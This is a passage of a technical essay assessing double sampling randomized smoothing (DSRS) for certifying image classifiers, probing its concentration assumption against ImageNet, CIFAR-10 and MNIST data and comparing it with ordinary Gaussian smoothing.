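| Gaussian augmentation | 1.550 → 1.629 (+5.1%) | 0.447 → 0.469 (+4.9%) | 0.677 → 0.750 (+10.8%) |
| Consistency | 1.645 → 1.730 (+5.2%) | 0.636 → 0.659 (+3.6%) | 0.796 → 0.862 (+8.3%) |
| SmoothMix | 1.716 → 1.806 (+5.2%) | 0.676 → 0.712 (+5.3%) | 0.490 → 0.525 (+7.1%) |

The relative gain is largest on ImageNet for every training method, as one would expect if concentration helps more in high dimension. However, the radii are still far below the theoretical value. At σ = 1, the theorem gives a radius of 7.8 for a perfectly concentrated ImageNet classifier, while the best average here is 0.862.

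In another experiment, Li and colleagues took an ImageNet network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise, smoothed it with the generalized Gaussian, and found that DSRS roughly doubled the certified radius. They attribute the smaller gains in the main benchmark to training with generalized Gaussian noise, which improves the Neyman-Pearson certificate but makes the networks less concentrated.

All of these comparisons use generalized Gaussian smoothing noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing, with strong training and a Neyman-Pearson certificate, certifies about as many images or slightly more. The benchmark therefore supports using DSRS for a classifier that already uses generalized Gaussian smoothing, but gives no reason to switch to that noise.

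DSRS adds little computing time. At σ = 0.5, solving for the radius takes 10.5 seconds per image on MNIST, 4.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet. Sampling for an ImageNet image takes about 200 seconds with either certificate, so the extra step adds less than 2%. The solver uses only the two probability intervals and a few noise parameters, so a larger network slows only the sampling.

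## Testing a trained network for concentration

The size of a DSRS certificate depends on how few errors the trained network makes close to the image. Li and colleagues measured how often an ImageNet network is right at each distance from an image.

### Accuracy by distance

Hadi Salman and colleagues trained the network in 2019 for Gaussian smoothing at σ = 0.5. Li and colleagues took every 500th ImageNet test image, 100 in all, and dropped the 11 that the network misclassified without noise. They drew 1,000 random directions around each of the other 89 images at each distance, in steps of 10, and recorded how often the network gave the true class.

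For the vast majority of these images, accuracy is almost 1 up to some threshold distance and almost 0 beyond it. Li and colleagues plot these accuracy curves next to the distribution of Gaussian noise lengths at σ = 0.5, which peaks at 194, and conclude that a "significant portion" of images can have the concentration property.

The second claim is weaker than the first because a sharp threshold helps only if it lies far enough from the image. An image whose accuracy collapses at distance 150 can have the property only for σ up to about 0.39. If we smooth it at σ = 0.5 with generalized Gaussian noise and m = d/2 − k = 4, more than half of its noisy copies lie beyond the threshold, and the true class loses its majority. Li and colleagues do not count how many of the 89 thresholds lie beyond 194.

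Gaussian noise of level s nearly always has a length close to s√d, so the accuracy at distance r is almost equal to P_A at noise level r/√d. On ImageNet, distance 100 corresponds to a noise level of 0.26 and distance 194 to 0.5. Anyone with ordinary smoothing code can therefore draw the curve by varying the noise level. The collapse at long distances may occur because a network trained at σ = 0.5 gets almost no training examples with noise much longer than 194.

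The test used a favourable network, which Li and colleagues chose as one of the best certifiably robust ImageNet classifiers. They credit its adversarial training with promoting concentration. The images may also have been favourable, since the network classified 89% of them correctly without noise, whereas Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% at σ = 0.25.

Shu and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from the same curves, that some robust classifiers are almost perfect on some ImageNet images up to a noise length of σ√d. They add that a realistic model can hardly be perfectly concentrated.

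### What a perfect curve leaves open

If the network classifies all 1,000 samples at some distance correctly, its error rate at that distance is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the theorem requires an error rate of zero.

As in the half-space argument for Q_A, errors this rare can lie very close to the image. A network that is wrong everywhere beyond a plane at distance 1.4 errs on only 0.3% of random perturbations of length 194, but an attacker who knows the direction can cross the plane with a perturbation of length 1.4. Even a million correct answers on random perturbations would only rule out such planes closer than 2.3.

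Measurements at shorter distances are even less informative about such errors. At distance 100, the plane at 1.4 would produce about one error in 20 million random directions. We would therefore expect the long flat part of the curve, where accuracy is almost 1, whether or not there are adversarial examples nearby.

The next table gives the accuracy of three made-up ImageNet classifiers. The first is right on one side of a plane at distance 1. The second is right only inside a ball of radius 195. The third is like the second but is also wrong beyond a plane at distance 2.5.

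| Distance | Plane at 1 | Ball of radius 195 | Ball cut by a plane at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 190 | 97.9% | 100% | 99.99998% |
| 200 | 97.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The test easily distinguishes the first classifier from the others, because a single plane cannot bring accuracy below one half. The published curves therefore show that this network's errors are not arranged like the half-space classifier's, at least at long distances. But the test would distinguish the third classifier from the second only about once in 5,000 repetitions, even though their smoothed versions have very different radii. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and generalized Gaussian noise with m = 4, the radius is about 59 for the second and below 2.5 for the third.

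The steps of 10 are also too coarse. For any P_con between 0.01 and 0.99, the concentration radius T lies between 193.2 and 194.8, where no measurement was taken. With the same generalized Gaussian noise, a classifier that is correct up to a distance of 180 and wrong beyond it has no certified radius. If the threshold is 190, the certified radius is 39, and if it is 200, the radius is 74, so one step on the published axis can decide whether there is a certificate.

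The gap also matters for the relaxed property. About 6% of the generalized Gaussian noise cut off at T has length between 190 and 194. If accuracy is near 1 at distance 190 and near 0 at 200, the curve is not enough to tell whether the exception mass is close to zero or close to 6%.

### How the dataset and the training change the curves

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained with generalized Gaussian noise at σ = 1. The curves are generally steeper on ImageNet, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the property holds better there.

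The three networks differ in their training as well as their data. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained for 150 epochs, or passes through the training data. Li and colleagues started the ImageNet network from one that Cohen and colleagues had trained with ordinary Gaussian noise, and trained it for only 10 more epochs. Some of the steepness of its curves may be left over from that earlier training. But its generalized Gaussian noise had the widest spread of lengths of the three, which should have flattened the curves if wide noise reduces concentration.

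The step size may also affect the comparison. Li and colleagues say they followed the same protocol on all three datasets. If that includes steps of 10, the MNIST curves have only two points between the image and the typical noise length of 28, compared with 38 points on ImageNet. A fair comparison would require dividing the distance by σ√d and using the same number of steps for each dataset.

Training noise appears to matter too. The ImageNet curves are flatter for the network trained with generalized Gaussian noise than for the Salman network, whose radius DSRS roughly doubled. This difference is Li and colleagues' evidence that lost concentration explains the smaller gains in their main benchmark. (One sentence in their appendix says that the Salman network is the one that sacrifices concentration, but their argument only works the other way round.)

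The spread of noise lengths seen in training is a plausible explanation. At σ = 1 on ImageNet, the middle 80% of Gaussian noise vectors have lengths between 387 and 389, while for the generalized Gaussian with m = 4 the range is 256 to 501. Training on the wider range may lead a network to classify some of the longer noise correctly, even if this lowers its accuracy on shorter noise. Accuracy would then decline gradually as noise length increases, instead of dropping at a sharp threshold.

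Training on generalized Gaussian noise also strengthens the baseline, because it raises P_A and with it the Neyman-Pearson radius. A network that is right only out to 194 gives the true class on about 57% of generalized Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, so its Neyman-Pearson radius is very small and easy to double. A larger baseline radius leaves less for DSRS to add, so lost concentration may not fully explain the smaller gain.

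The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training noise, because the networks also differ in noise level and training method. The Salman network used σ = 0.5 and adversarial training, while the other used σ = 1 and plain training on noisy copies. The twofold gain also appears to come from runs with 200,000 to 800,000 samples per image, whereas the benchmark used 100,000.

Shu and colleagues make a closer comparison on CIFAR-10. They certified networks trained with the two kinds of noise, using DSRS with the same generalized Gaussian smoothing for both. The average certified radius was 0.437 after training with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.480 after training with generalized Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues hope that training methods that preserve concentration will favour DSRS. These results suggest that ordinary Gaussian training does not favour DSRS on CIFAR-10, even if it makes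 the network more concentrated.

### Evidence from the certificates

Comparing two choices of second distribution tests for concentration indirectly. Sampling noise cut off at T measures how often f is right inside a ball. A second generalized Gaussian with a lower noise level also puts more weight on short noise, but has no sharp boundary. If f's accuracy drops sharply at some noise length, the cut-off noise should be the better choice, because the ball can match the region where f is right. If accuracy declines gradually, no ball separates the correct answers from the errors, so the cut-off noise loses this advantage.

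At radius 2.0, the cut-off noise came out ahead only on ImageNet. Averaging Li and colleagues' certified accuracies for the same σ = 1 networks over all twelve radii from 0.25 to 3.0 gives:

| Dataset | Neyman-Pearson | Gain, noise cut off at T | Gain, lower noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47.8% | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
| ImageNet | 20.6% | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |

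On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the lower noise level does at least as well as the cut-off noise at every radius, and the cut-off noise's average gain is only about two thirds as large. On ImageNet, the two are nearly tied. The cut-off noise does better at seven radii, including 1.25 (27.0% against 26.5%) and 3.0 (5.7% against 5.3%), and the lower noise level does better at the other five, including 0.25 (42.9% against 42.5%) and 2.25 (14.6% against 14.2%).

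Li and colleagues conjecture that the cut-off noise works better where the concentration property holds better. The results fit this to the extent that the cut-off noise does worse on CIFAR-10 but ties on ImageNet, where the curves are steepest. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the weaker results on CIFAR-10, since the rule for choosing T came from that dataset. But the comparison uses only one network per dataset, and a tie on ImageNet is weak evidence that the region of correct answers is ball-shaped.

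Shu and colleagues offer another indirect test, based on the exponent η of the smoothing noise. Smaller exponents help a perfectly concentrated classifier but lower the certified accuracy of trained networks under DSRS at radius 2.0.

| η | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 20.2% |
| 8 | 6.6% | 20.7% |

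They say the reversal occurs because real classifiers do not perfectly satisfy the property. That is very likely true, but this experiment is poor evidence for it. In their simulations, larger exponents also give larger radii when Q_A is below 1, and a finite sample can never establish that Q_A equals 1. A perfectly concentrated network could therefore produce the same ranking.

### A stricter protocol

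A better test would combine random sampling, which measures how common errors are, with a search for errors too rare to sample. For one network and a set of test images, it could run as follows.

1. Before measuring anything, fix σ, T, the second noise distribution and the largest acceptable exception mass q. Keep misclassified images in the set and count them as failures. In the published test, this alone would limit the share of images with the property to 89%.
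2. Find each image's threshold with 1,000 random directions per distance. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, use steps of 0.5 between 185 and 200 and steps of 10 elsewhere.
3. Estimate the exception mass with fresh samples from the second noise. For the generalized Gaussian, draw t from Gamma(m, 1), set the length to σ√(dt/m), and draw again if it exceeds T. For the direction, divide a Gaussian vector by its length.
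4. Turn the number of errors into an upper confidence bound with the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The image passes if the bound is at most q.
5. Search the ball for errors by following the gradient of the network's scores towards a wrong class. Start from the image itself and from several noisy copies, and record the shortest perturbation that changes the answer.
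6. Report the confidence bound and the shortest error for each image, along with the share of all images that pass step 4 and the share for which step 5 finds no error within T.

If no errors occur, bounding the exception mass at 0.01% with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 samples, and 0.001% takes about 300,000. The relaxed property can still hold if there are a few errors, since three errors in 100,000 samples give a bound of 0.008%. Dividing the 5% error probability by 100 allows a joint statement about 100 images, but requires about two and a half times as many samples per image.

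Sampling 300,000 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet images would take about a day on one graphics card, based on the times Shu and colleagues report.

The search in step 5 can refute the exact property but cannot confirm it, because a stronger attack might find an error that the search missed. Since the network's scores are continuous, one error that is not a tie breaks the property for every T greater than that error's distance from the input. The search should cover the whole ball, including points with pixel values below 0 or above 1, because the noise can produce them and the definition includes them. Errors at valid images deserve a separate entry because an attacker can use only those.

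An image can pass the relaxed test and fail the exact one, with both results correct. This happens when its exception mass is below 0.001% but there is an error at distance 2. DSRS can then still give the image a certificate, but the √d theorem does not apply.

One could test how training affects concentration by running this protocol on pairs of networks that have the same architecture, σ and training method and differ only in training noise.

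### Newer models

It is unclear whether anyone has measured such curves for a model from 2025 or 2026, though researchers have applied smoothing to newer kinds of model. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certifies models that take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, keeps the prompt fixed, and uses a second model to sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. The radius is again σΦ⁻¹(P_A), with a Clopper-Pearson bound for P_A, so the certificate does not depend on where the errors lie.

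Testing concentration on such a model would be harder, because the model that sorts the answers also makes mistakes. If it mislabels a share ε of the answers in either direction, then by Seferis and colleagues' formula the true rate of correct answers is

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

where q is the observed rate. With ε = 1%, a perfectly concentrated model would appear to err on 1% of the noise in the ball. To bound the exception mass at 0.01%, one would have to know ε to about that precision.

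Each answer also takes much longer to compute than an image label. Seferis and colleagues argue that certification can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual with little loss of radius. So few samples may be enough for P_A, but 100 samples with no exceptions only bound the exception mass at 3%.

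## What the exact property rules out

Li and colleagues call the conditions of their theorem "mild", and Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, repeat the word in an independent reproduction of the method. Published criticism of the assumption seems scarce. The closest to an objection is Shu and colleagues' remark that real classifiers "do not satisfy the concentration property well". The stronger objections below follow from the definition itself, so they apply to every base classifier.

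### Images of different classes must lie 2T apart

If f has the concentration property with the same radius T at two images with different labels, the images must be at least 2T apart. If they were closer, the balls of radius T around them would overlap in a region with positive volume. The property would then require f to give both labels at almost every point of that region, which is impossible.

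The contradiction holds even if we consider only images with valid pixel values. The middle of the lens is the average of the two images, which is one such image and looks like a double exposure.

The same principle appears in work on the ℓ∞ norm. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) notes that robustness at radius r requires a dataset to be r-separated, meaning that images of different classes are at least 2r apart. The paper also constructs a network that is robust at every image in such a dataset by giving each input the label of the nearest image. The same construction works in ℓ2, because if classes are at least 2T apart, any point within T of an image is at least T from every image of another class. So for a finite set of images, some classifier has the property at all of them if and only if the classes are at least 2T apart.

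Since T is about σ√d, two images at distance 2T have a root-mean-square difference of about 2σ per pixel value. At σ = 0.5 that difference is 1, the whole range from black to white, so nearly every value must be pure black in one image and pure white in the other. On ImageNet with P_con = 0.5, the 150,528 differences can fall short of the full range by only about 85 brightness levels in total. Once P_con exceeds about 0.5005, 2T is greater than the largest possible distance between two images, so no two images of different classes can both have the property.

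The limit on σ is lower with more than two classes. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, the squared pairwise differences add up to at most 2, so the average squared distance between three images is at most 2d/3. Three images from different classes can therefore all have the property only for σ up to about 0.41. The same argument, applied to any choice of one image from each of ImageNet's thousand classes, gives a limit of 0.354.

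At σ = 1, T is about √d, so the ball around any ordinary photograph contains the entire pixel cube. A network with the property at even one photograph of a dog would have to classify almost every possible image as a dog. *Position* uses a similar classifier, which gives the same class with probability 0.75 everywhere, to show that a model can have a certificate at every point and still be useless.

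### Real distances at σ = 0.25

At σ = 0.25, the required root-mean-square difference is 0.5, which is less absurd and worth comparing with real images. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They used 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 98,139 from TinyImageNet, after removing duplicates and corrupted images. The table gives the smallest and largest of these distances. The last column gives the largest σ at which every image in the sample could have the property at once.

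| Dataset | Nearest other class | Root-mean-square difference | 2T at σ = 0.25 | Largest σ for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.03–10.18 | 0.11–0.36 | 14.0 | 0.054 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.61–18.57 | 0.07–0.34 | 27.7 | 0.033 |
| TinyImageNet | 5.24–47.49 | 0.05–0.43 | 55.4 | 0.024 |

In all three samples, every image has an image of another class well within 2T, so f lacks the property either at the image itself or at its nearest neighbour from another class. Lowering P_con does not help much, since at P_con = 0.01 the MNIST requirement is still 13.2.

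We cannot infer from these figures what share of images can have the property. It could hold at every picture of a 1, for example, if it failed at all the nearby pictures of other digits. But it cannot hold across the dataset unless σ is far below the 0.25 to 1 that Li and colleagues use. At the values of σ in the last column, the theorem's radius of 0.02σ√d is only 0.03 on MNIST, 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet.

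Conflicting labels are a separate problem, but they are too rare to matter here. Two identical images with different labels cannot both have the property for any T above zero. *OCCAM* (2024) reports 8 duplicate images with different labels among 40,000 from ImageNet, and 4 among 40,000 from TinyImageNet.

The classes are too close together for the exact property, although researchers often describe these datasets as well separated. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes always differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, about seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. This separation is more than enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust to ordinary attacks. But the concentration ball is much larger than those attacks, because it allows every pixel value to change by about σ at once. Two images that differ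 by at most 0.212 in every pixel value can both have the property only if σ is at most about 0.106.

### One wrong point is enough

For a network with continuous class scores, a single strictly misclassified point in the ball breaks the property, because it is surrounded by a neighbourhood of errors with positive volume. If the wrong class outscores the correct one by g at that point, and the difference between their scores changes by at most L per unit of distance, the neighbourhood has a radius of at least g/L.

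The exact property fails even when the neighbourhood of errors is far too small for sampling to find. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, for example, a region of errors with radius 1 takes up about 10⁻³⁴⁴⁰⁰⁰ of the ball's volume.

A single adversarial example within T therefore refutes the property, and such examples are easy to find. Risse and colleagues attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks, four of them trained for robustness, by changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. The share of test images that a network misclassified, with or without the attack, ranged from 73% for the best network to 100% for the one with standard training. These changes have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10, which is the concentration radius for σ = 0.031. So even the best network lacks the property at nearly three quarters of the test images for any σ above 0.031. None of the five was trained for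 smoothing, so a good base classifier might do better, but it would have to make no errors within a distance of 13.9 to have the property at σ = 0.25.

Other images in the dataset can refute the property without any attack. The property at a picture of a dog requires the network to answer "dog" everywhere in the ball around that picture, so a correctly classified picture of a cat inside the ball violates it. Every correctly classified image of another class must therefore be at least T away from the picture of the dog.

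At σ = 0.5, T is 14.0 on MNIST, 27.7 on CIFAR-10 and 55.4 on TinyImageNet, which in each case is more than the dataset's largest nearest distance in the table. So a network that correctly classifies every image in one of these samples does not have the property at any of them. At σ = 0.25, T is half as large and falls within each dataset's range of nearest distances, so the network could still have the property at the most isolated images.

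Risse and colleagues did not measure full-size ImageNet photographs, but TinyImageNet gives a rough idea. Enlarging two pictures does not change their root-mean-square difference, although the finer detail in the originals probably adds something to it. On TinyImageNet, the largest difference between a picture and its nearest neighbour is 0.43, but the exact property requires 0.5 at σ = 0.5, the noise level of the published accuracy curves. So probably few, if any, ImageNet photographs could have the property at that noise level with a network that classifies their neighbours correctly.

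*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) supports the same conclusion with a general theorem. It proves that, for any classifier, almost all images in some class lie very close to an image outside it, relative to the typical distance between two images. T is not small on that scale, since it is 0.25√d at σ = 0.25, and two images of random pixel values are about 0.41√d apart. However, the theorem covers every possible array of pixel values, almost all of which look like static, so it does not establish the same result for photographs.

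### Where the √d comes from

The theorem assumes that the base classifier is right almost everywhere within a radius T of about σ√d, and guarantees that the smoothed classifier is right within 0.02σ√d. The guaranteed radius is thus about a fiftieth of the assumed one. If the network's scores are continuous, no wrong class scores highest anywhere inside the ball of radius T, so apart from ties the unsmoothed network is already robust out to T. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, T is about 194 and the guaranteed radius for the smoothed classifier is 3.9.

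If the premise holds, smoothing with weaker Gaussian noise certifies a much larger radius. When the noise level s is half of σ, the limiting radius √d·√(σ² − s²) is about 0.87σ√d, which is 168 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5.

In high dimension, noise of length T/2 gives a certified radius of 0.87T for any T. If the assumed ball had radius T = 10 in every dimension, the certified radius would be 8.7 in every dimension. If T grew like d^(1/4), so would the certified radius. The radius in the theorem grows like √d because the definition of the property makes T grow like √d.

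The premise is so strong that even the second noise distribution becomes unnecessary. At half the noise level, a Gaussian noise vector leaves the ball only if its squared length is four times the mean. By the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for the tails of a distribution, the probability of this is at most

exp(−(d/2)(4 − 1 − ln 4)) ≈ exp(−0.81d).

On ImageNet this is below 10⁻⁵²⁰⁰⁰. Putting the corresponding P_A into the ordinary formula, with σ/2 as the noise level, gives a Neyman-Pearson certificate of about 0.64σ√d, or 123 at σ = 0.5. This certificate also grows like √d and depends only on P_A. The barrier results do not rule it out, because they constrain little when P_A is this close to 1. Wu and colleagues' bound, for example, applies only when P_A is below about 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷.

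The concentration theorem gets past the barriers only for classifiers that are already robust at a distance of σ√d. It does not show that smoothing can make an ordinary network robust at that scale. The theorem also lacks what Blum and colleagues call a "major strength" of randomized smoothing, which is that the method needs no assumption about the base classifier.

### In defence of the assumption

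Li and colleagues ask what kind of extra information, if any, can get a certificate past the barrier, and they offer the concentration property as a sufficient condition. The charge that the assumption contains its conclusion is right about the growth rate, but it does not address this question. A certifier does not know in advance that a network is robust and has to infer it from a few measured probabilities. For an ImageNet classifier that is right exactly inside the ball, adding Q_A raises the provable radius from at most about 5σ to 111σ. This result concerns certificates at a fixed noise level and does not require any existing network to have the property.

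The objection about overlapping balls is also much weaker if we allow a few errors. If two ImageNet photographs have a root-mean-square difference of 0.4, their balls overlap at σ = 0.25, but the overlap takes up only about 10⁻³³⁰⁰⁰ of either ball. A classifier can divide this region between the two labels and still be right on practically all the noise around both photographs.

The distances that Risse and colleagues measured show how far this goes. Consider a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest image in the sample. It errs on a noisy copy of an image only if the copy is closer to some image of another class, so the noise must reach more than halfway towards that image. For the closest CIFAR-10 pair, half the distance is 1.8, or 7.2σ at σ = 0.25, and Gaussian noise goes that far in a given direction with probability 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. Multiplying by 10,000 possible neighbours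 bounds the total error at every image in the sample:

| Dataset | Error under Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| MNIST | below 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CIFAR-10 | below 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| TinyImageNet | below 6 × 10⁻²¹ |

So a near-exact version of the property can hold at every image in these samples at once, at a noise level where the exact version cannot. At σ = 0.5 the same bound is still below 1% on TinyImageNet, but it is too loose to be useful on the other two. A nearest-image rule classifies new photographs poorly, so this shows only that the geometry allows a near-exact version. Li and colleagues' wording, that the property "may be almost true" on large datasets, is much easier to defend than the exact property.

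The theorem needs the exact property, because a fixed exception mass, however small, stops the certified radius from growing with √d. In the closest CIFAR-10 pair, for example, the exact property at σ = 0.25 would give each image a radius of about 3.2 under the generalized Gaussian. But the images are 3.61 apart, so any smoothed classifier that assigns them different classes can certify radii that add up to at most 3.61. The near-exact property holds at both images, but it cannot give both a radius of 3.2.

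The radius the theorem guarantees is small enough to avoid this conflict. At σ = 0.5, two images can both have a certified radius of 0.02σ√d if their root-mean-square difference is at least 0.02, and the smallest difference in the three samples is 0.05. The measured distances therefore rule out the theorem's premise at that noise level, but not the guaranteed radius.

The certificates that DSRS computes from samples are valid whether or not the property holds. Gupta and colleagues independently reproduced their advantage over the Neyman-Pearson certificate by repeating the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments three times. For plain training on noisy images at σ = 1, they certified 32.7% of MNIST images and 6.2% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.0, slightly below Li and colleagues' DSRS results but above the Neyman-Pearson ones.

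The reproduction by Gupta and colleagues supports the method more than the assumption. They list growth with √d among the claims to verify, but their new evidence is a larger average radius on two small datasets, which cannot establish a growth rate. Their second noise distribution was also a generalized Gaussian with a lower noise level, so they never measured accuracy inside a concentration ball. When they switched to ordinary Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, DSRS lost its advantage, with an average certified radius of 0.496 compared with 0.503 for the Neyman-Pearson certificate. Both were larger than the 0.467 that DSRS reached with the generalized Gaussian.

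## What to use when a classifier is not concentrated

On trained networks, ordinary Gaussian noise certifies the most images, and larger exponents η certify more than smaller ones. A small η suits a perfectly concentrated classifier.

### The exponent on trained networks

Shu and colleagues trained networks with generalized Gaussian noise, then kept each network fixed and changed only the smoothing noise. They varied η while holding k at d/2 − 6 on CIFAR-10 and d/2 − 4 on ImageNet. They certified 1,000 test images from each dataset with DSRS, using noise cut off at T for the second run.

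The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at each radius, using the best of the noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The last row gives results for the same networks with ordinary Gaussian noise, which has no factor ‖ε‖^(−2k).

| Smoothing noise | Radius 0.25 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 54.9% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| η = 1 | 57.0% | 32.8% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
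| η = 2 | 58.4% | 35.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| η = 4 | 58.7% | 36.4% | 13.2% | 6.8% |
| η = 8 | 59.1% | 36.8% | 14.5% | 8.6% |
| Ordinary Gaussian | 59.6% | 38.0% | 17.4% | 10.1% |

Increasing η from 2 to 8 adds less than one percentage point to certified accuracy at radius 0.25, but at radius 3.25 it raises certified accuracy from 2.2% to 8.6%, the largest gain in the experiment. The order is the same on CIFAR-10, with smaller differences.

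Shu and colleagues offer two explanations. When the noise has a larger exponent, networks predict the true class more often, and the same measured probabilities support a larger radius.

### Why a narrower spread of lengths helps

Both effects come from how much the noise length varies. With d/2 − k = 4, the standard deviation of the length is 51% of its mean at η = 0.5, 25% at η = 2 and 15% at η = 8. For ordinary Gaussian noise on ImageNet it is 0.18%.

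The table shows how this changes P_A on ImageNet for a hypothetical network that is right on all noise up to some distance and wrong beyond it, using two values for that distance.

| Smoothing noise | Right out to σ√d | Right out to 1.3σ√d |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 67% | 84% |
| η = 2 | 57% | 90% |
| η = 8 | 49% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary Gaussian | 50% | 100% |

The concentration theorems use the first distance, where a small exponent gives the true class the clearest majority. But a certificate from a finite sample can reach a large radius only if P_A is close to 1. If a network still classifies correctly somewhat beyond σ√d, large exponents bring P_A close to 1, while small exponents produce too many very long noise vectors to do so.

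For the second effect, Shu and colleagues computed DSRS radii for fixed probabilities, with σ = 1, d/2 − k = 5 and a ball that holds half of the smoothing noise. At P_A = 0.8 and Q_A = 0.9, the radius rises from 0.675 for η = 0.5 to 0.833 for η = 2 and 0.878 for η = 8.

A half-space classifier explains most of this. A noise vector of length s has a component along the shift δ that is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation s/√d. If the length varies, short vectors crowd extra probability near zero, so a plane that leaves P_A = 0.6 on the correct side has to stand closer to the image. Its distance is about

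0.253σ / E[σ√d/‖ε‖],

where 0.253 is Φ⁻¹(0.6). The average in the denominator is 1 if the length is constant and rises as the lengths spread out. It is 1.35 at η = 0.5, 1.08 at η = 2 and 1.03 at η = 8, which gives distances of 0.188σ, 0.234σ and 0.247σ. These agree to three decimals with the radii that Shu and colleagues computed for P_A = Q_A = 0.6.

The formula also shows why raising η further soon stops helping. The factor ‖ε‖^(−2k) keeps some short vectors in the noise however large η becomes, and at d/2 − k = 4 the spread of lengths never falls below 11% of the mean. In the simulations, going from η = 32 to η = 64 adds at most 0.001 to the radius. Shu and colleagues suspect that ordinary Gaussian noise is the upper limit for the whole family. The formula is consistent with this at P_A = 0.6, where a constant length gives a radius of 0.253σ and any spread gives a smaller one.

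### Ordinary Gaussian noise as the default

At radius 2.0 on ImageNet, ordinary Gaussian noise certifies 21.5% of images and the best generalized setting, η = 8, certifies 20.7%. Gaussian noise does at least as well as η = 8 at all fourteen radii on both datasets. If anything, the test favoured the generalized noise, because the networks were trained on it.

Without the factor ‖ε‖^(−2k), the exponent hardly matters. Shu and colleagues varied it from 1 to 8, and certified accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.7 points at any radius. They explain this with a formula for the P_A needed to certify a radius r in high dimension:

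P_A = B(1/2 + r/(2σ√d)),

where B is the distribution function of Beta((d−1)/2, (d−1)/2). The exponent does not appear, because it affects only the thickness of the noise shell. As d grows, the right-hand side approaches Φ(r/σ), which is the Neyman-Pearson certificate for Gaussian noise.

Better training does not change the ranking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that well-trained Gaussian smoothing is at most slightly ahead, but results from Xia and colleagues suggest a larger lead. Both groups used Consistency training.

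| Dataset and method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, generalized Gaussian with DSRS | 52.5% | 35.2% | 20.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary Gaussian | 57.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet, generalized Gaussian with DSRS | 52.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary Gaussian | 54.0% | 42.2% | 35.0% |

The two groups used different test images and trained for different lengths of time, so a gap of one or two points means little. The seven-point gap at radius 1.5 on ImageNet is harder to attribute to those differences. Ordinary Gaussian noise is the better starting point when there is no evidence that a network is concentrated.

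Ordinary smoothing was still the baseline in 2026. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports a certified accuracy of 56.1% for it on ImageNet at radius 0.14, with σ = 0.5 and 2,000 passes through the network per image. A verification method without smoothing reached 35.0% at that radius, using a different architecture and a single pass. The smoothing figure was obtained with a small sampling budget and an allowed error of 5%, so it is not a record. The radius is also small enough to certify with a P_A of 0.61.

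The paper proposes running a quick test first and computing the full certificate only when the test rejects an image. This cuts the average number of passes to 829 and approves 72% of images, compared with 70% for smoothing alone. But the guarantee becomes an average over future inputs. The method may approve up to 5% of them even though an attack has changed the answer, and nobody can tell which ones.

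### Other facts that can enlarge the radius

Concentration is one of several properties of a base classifier that can rule out the half-space. The others don't require an unproved claim about a large ball, because the certifier either measures the property or designs the classifier to have it.

| Fact about the classifier | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in the ball of radius T | Assumed | Probably false for most images |
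| Accuracy under a second noise, Q_A | Measured | Half of the samples |
| Gradient of the smoothed probability | Measured | Up to a million samples or more |
| Lipschitz bound | Built in | Accuracy |
| Dependence on a low-dimensional projection | Built in | Accuracy |
| Separate networks for two halves of the image | Built in | Two networks, each with half the pixels |

### Measuring the gradient

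In 2020, Mohapatra et al. and Levine et al. proposed measuring how fast the smoothed probability of the true class changes as the input moves. The certifier can estimate this gradient from noisy copies of the input, so it doesn't need access to the network's weights.

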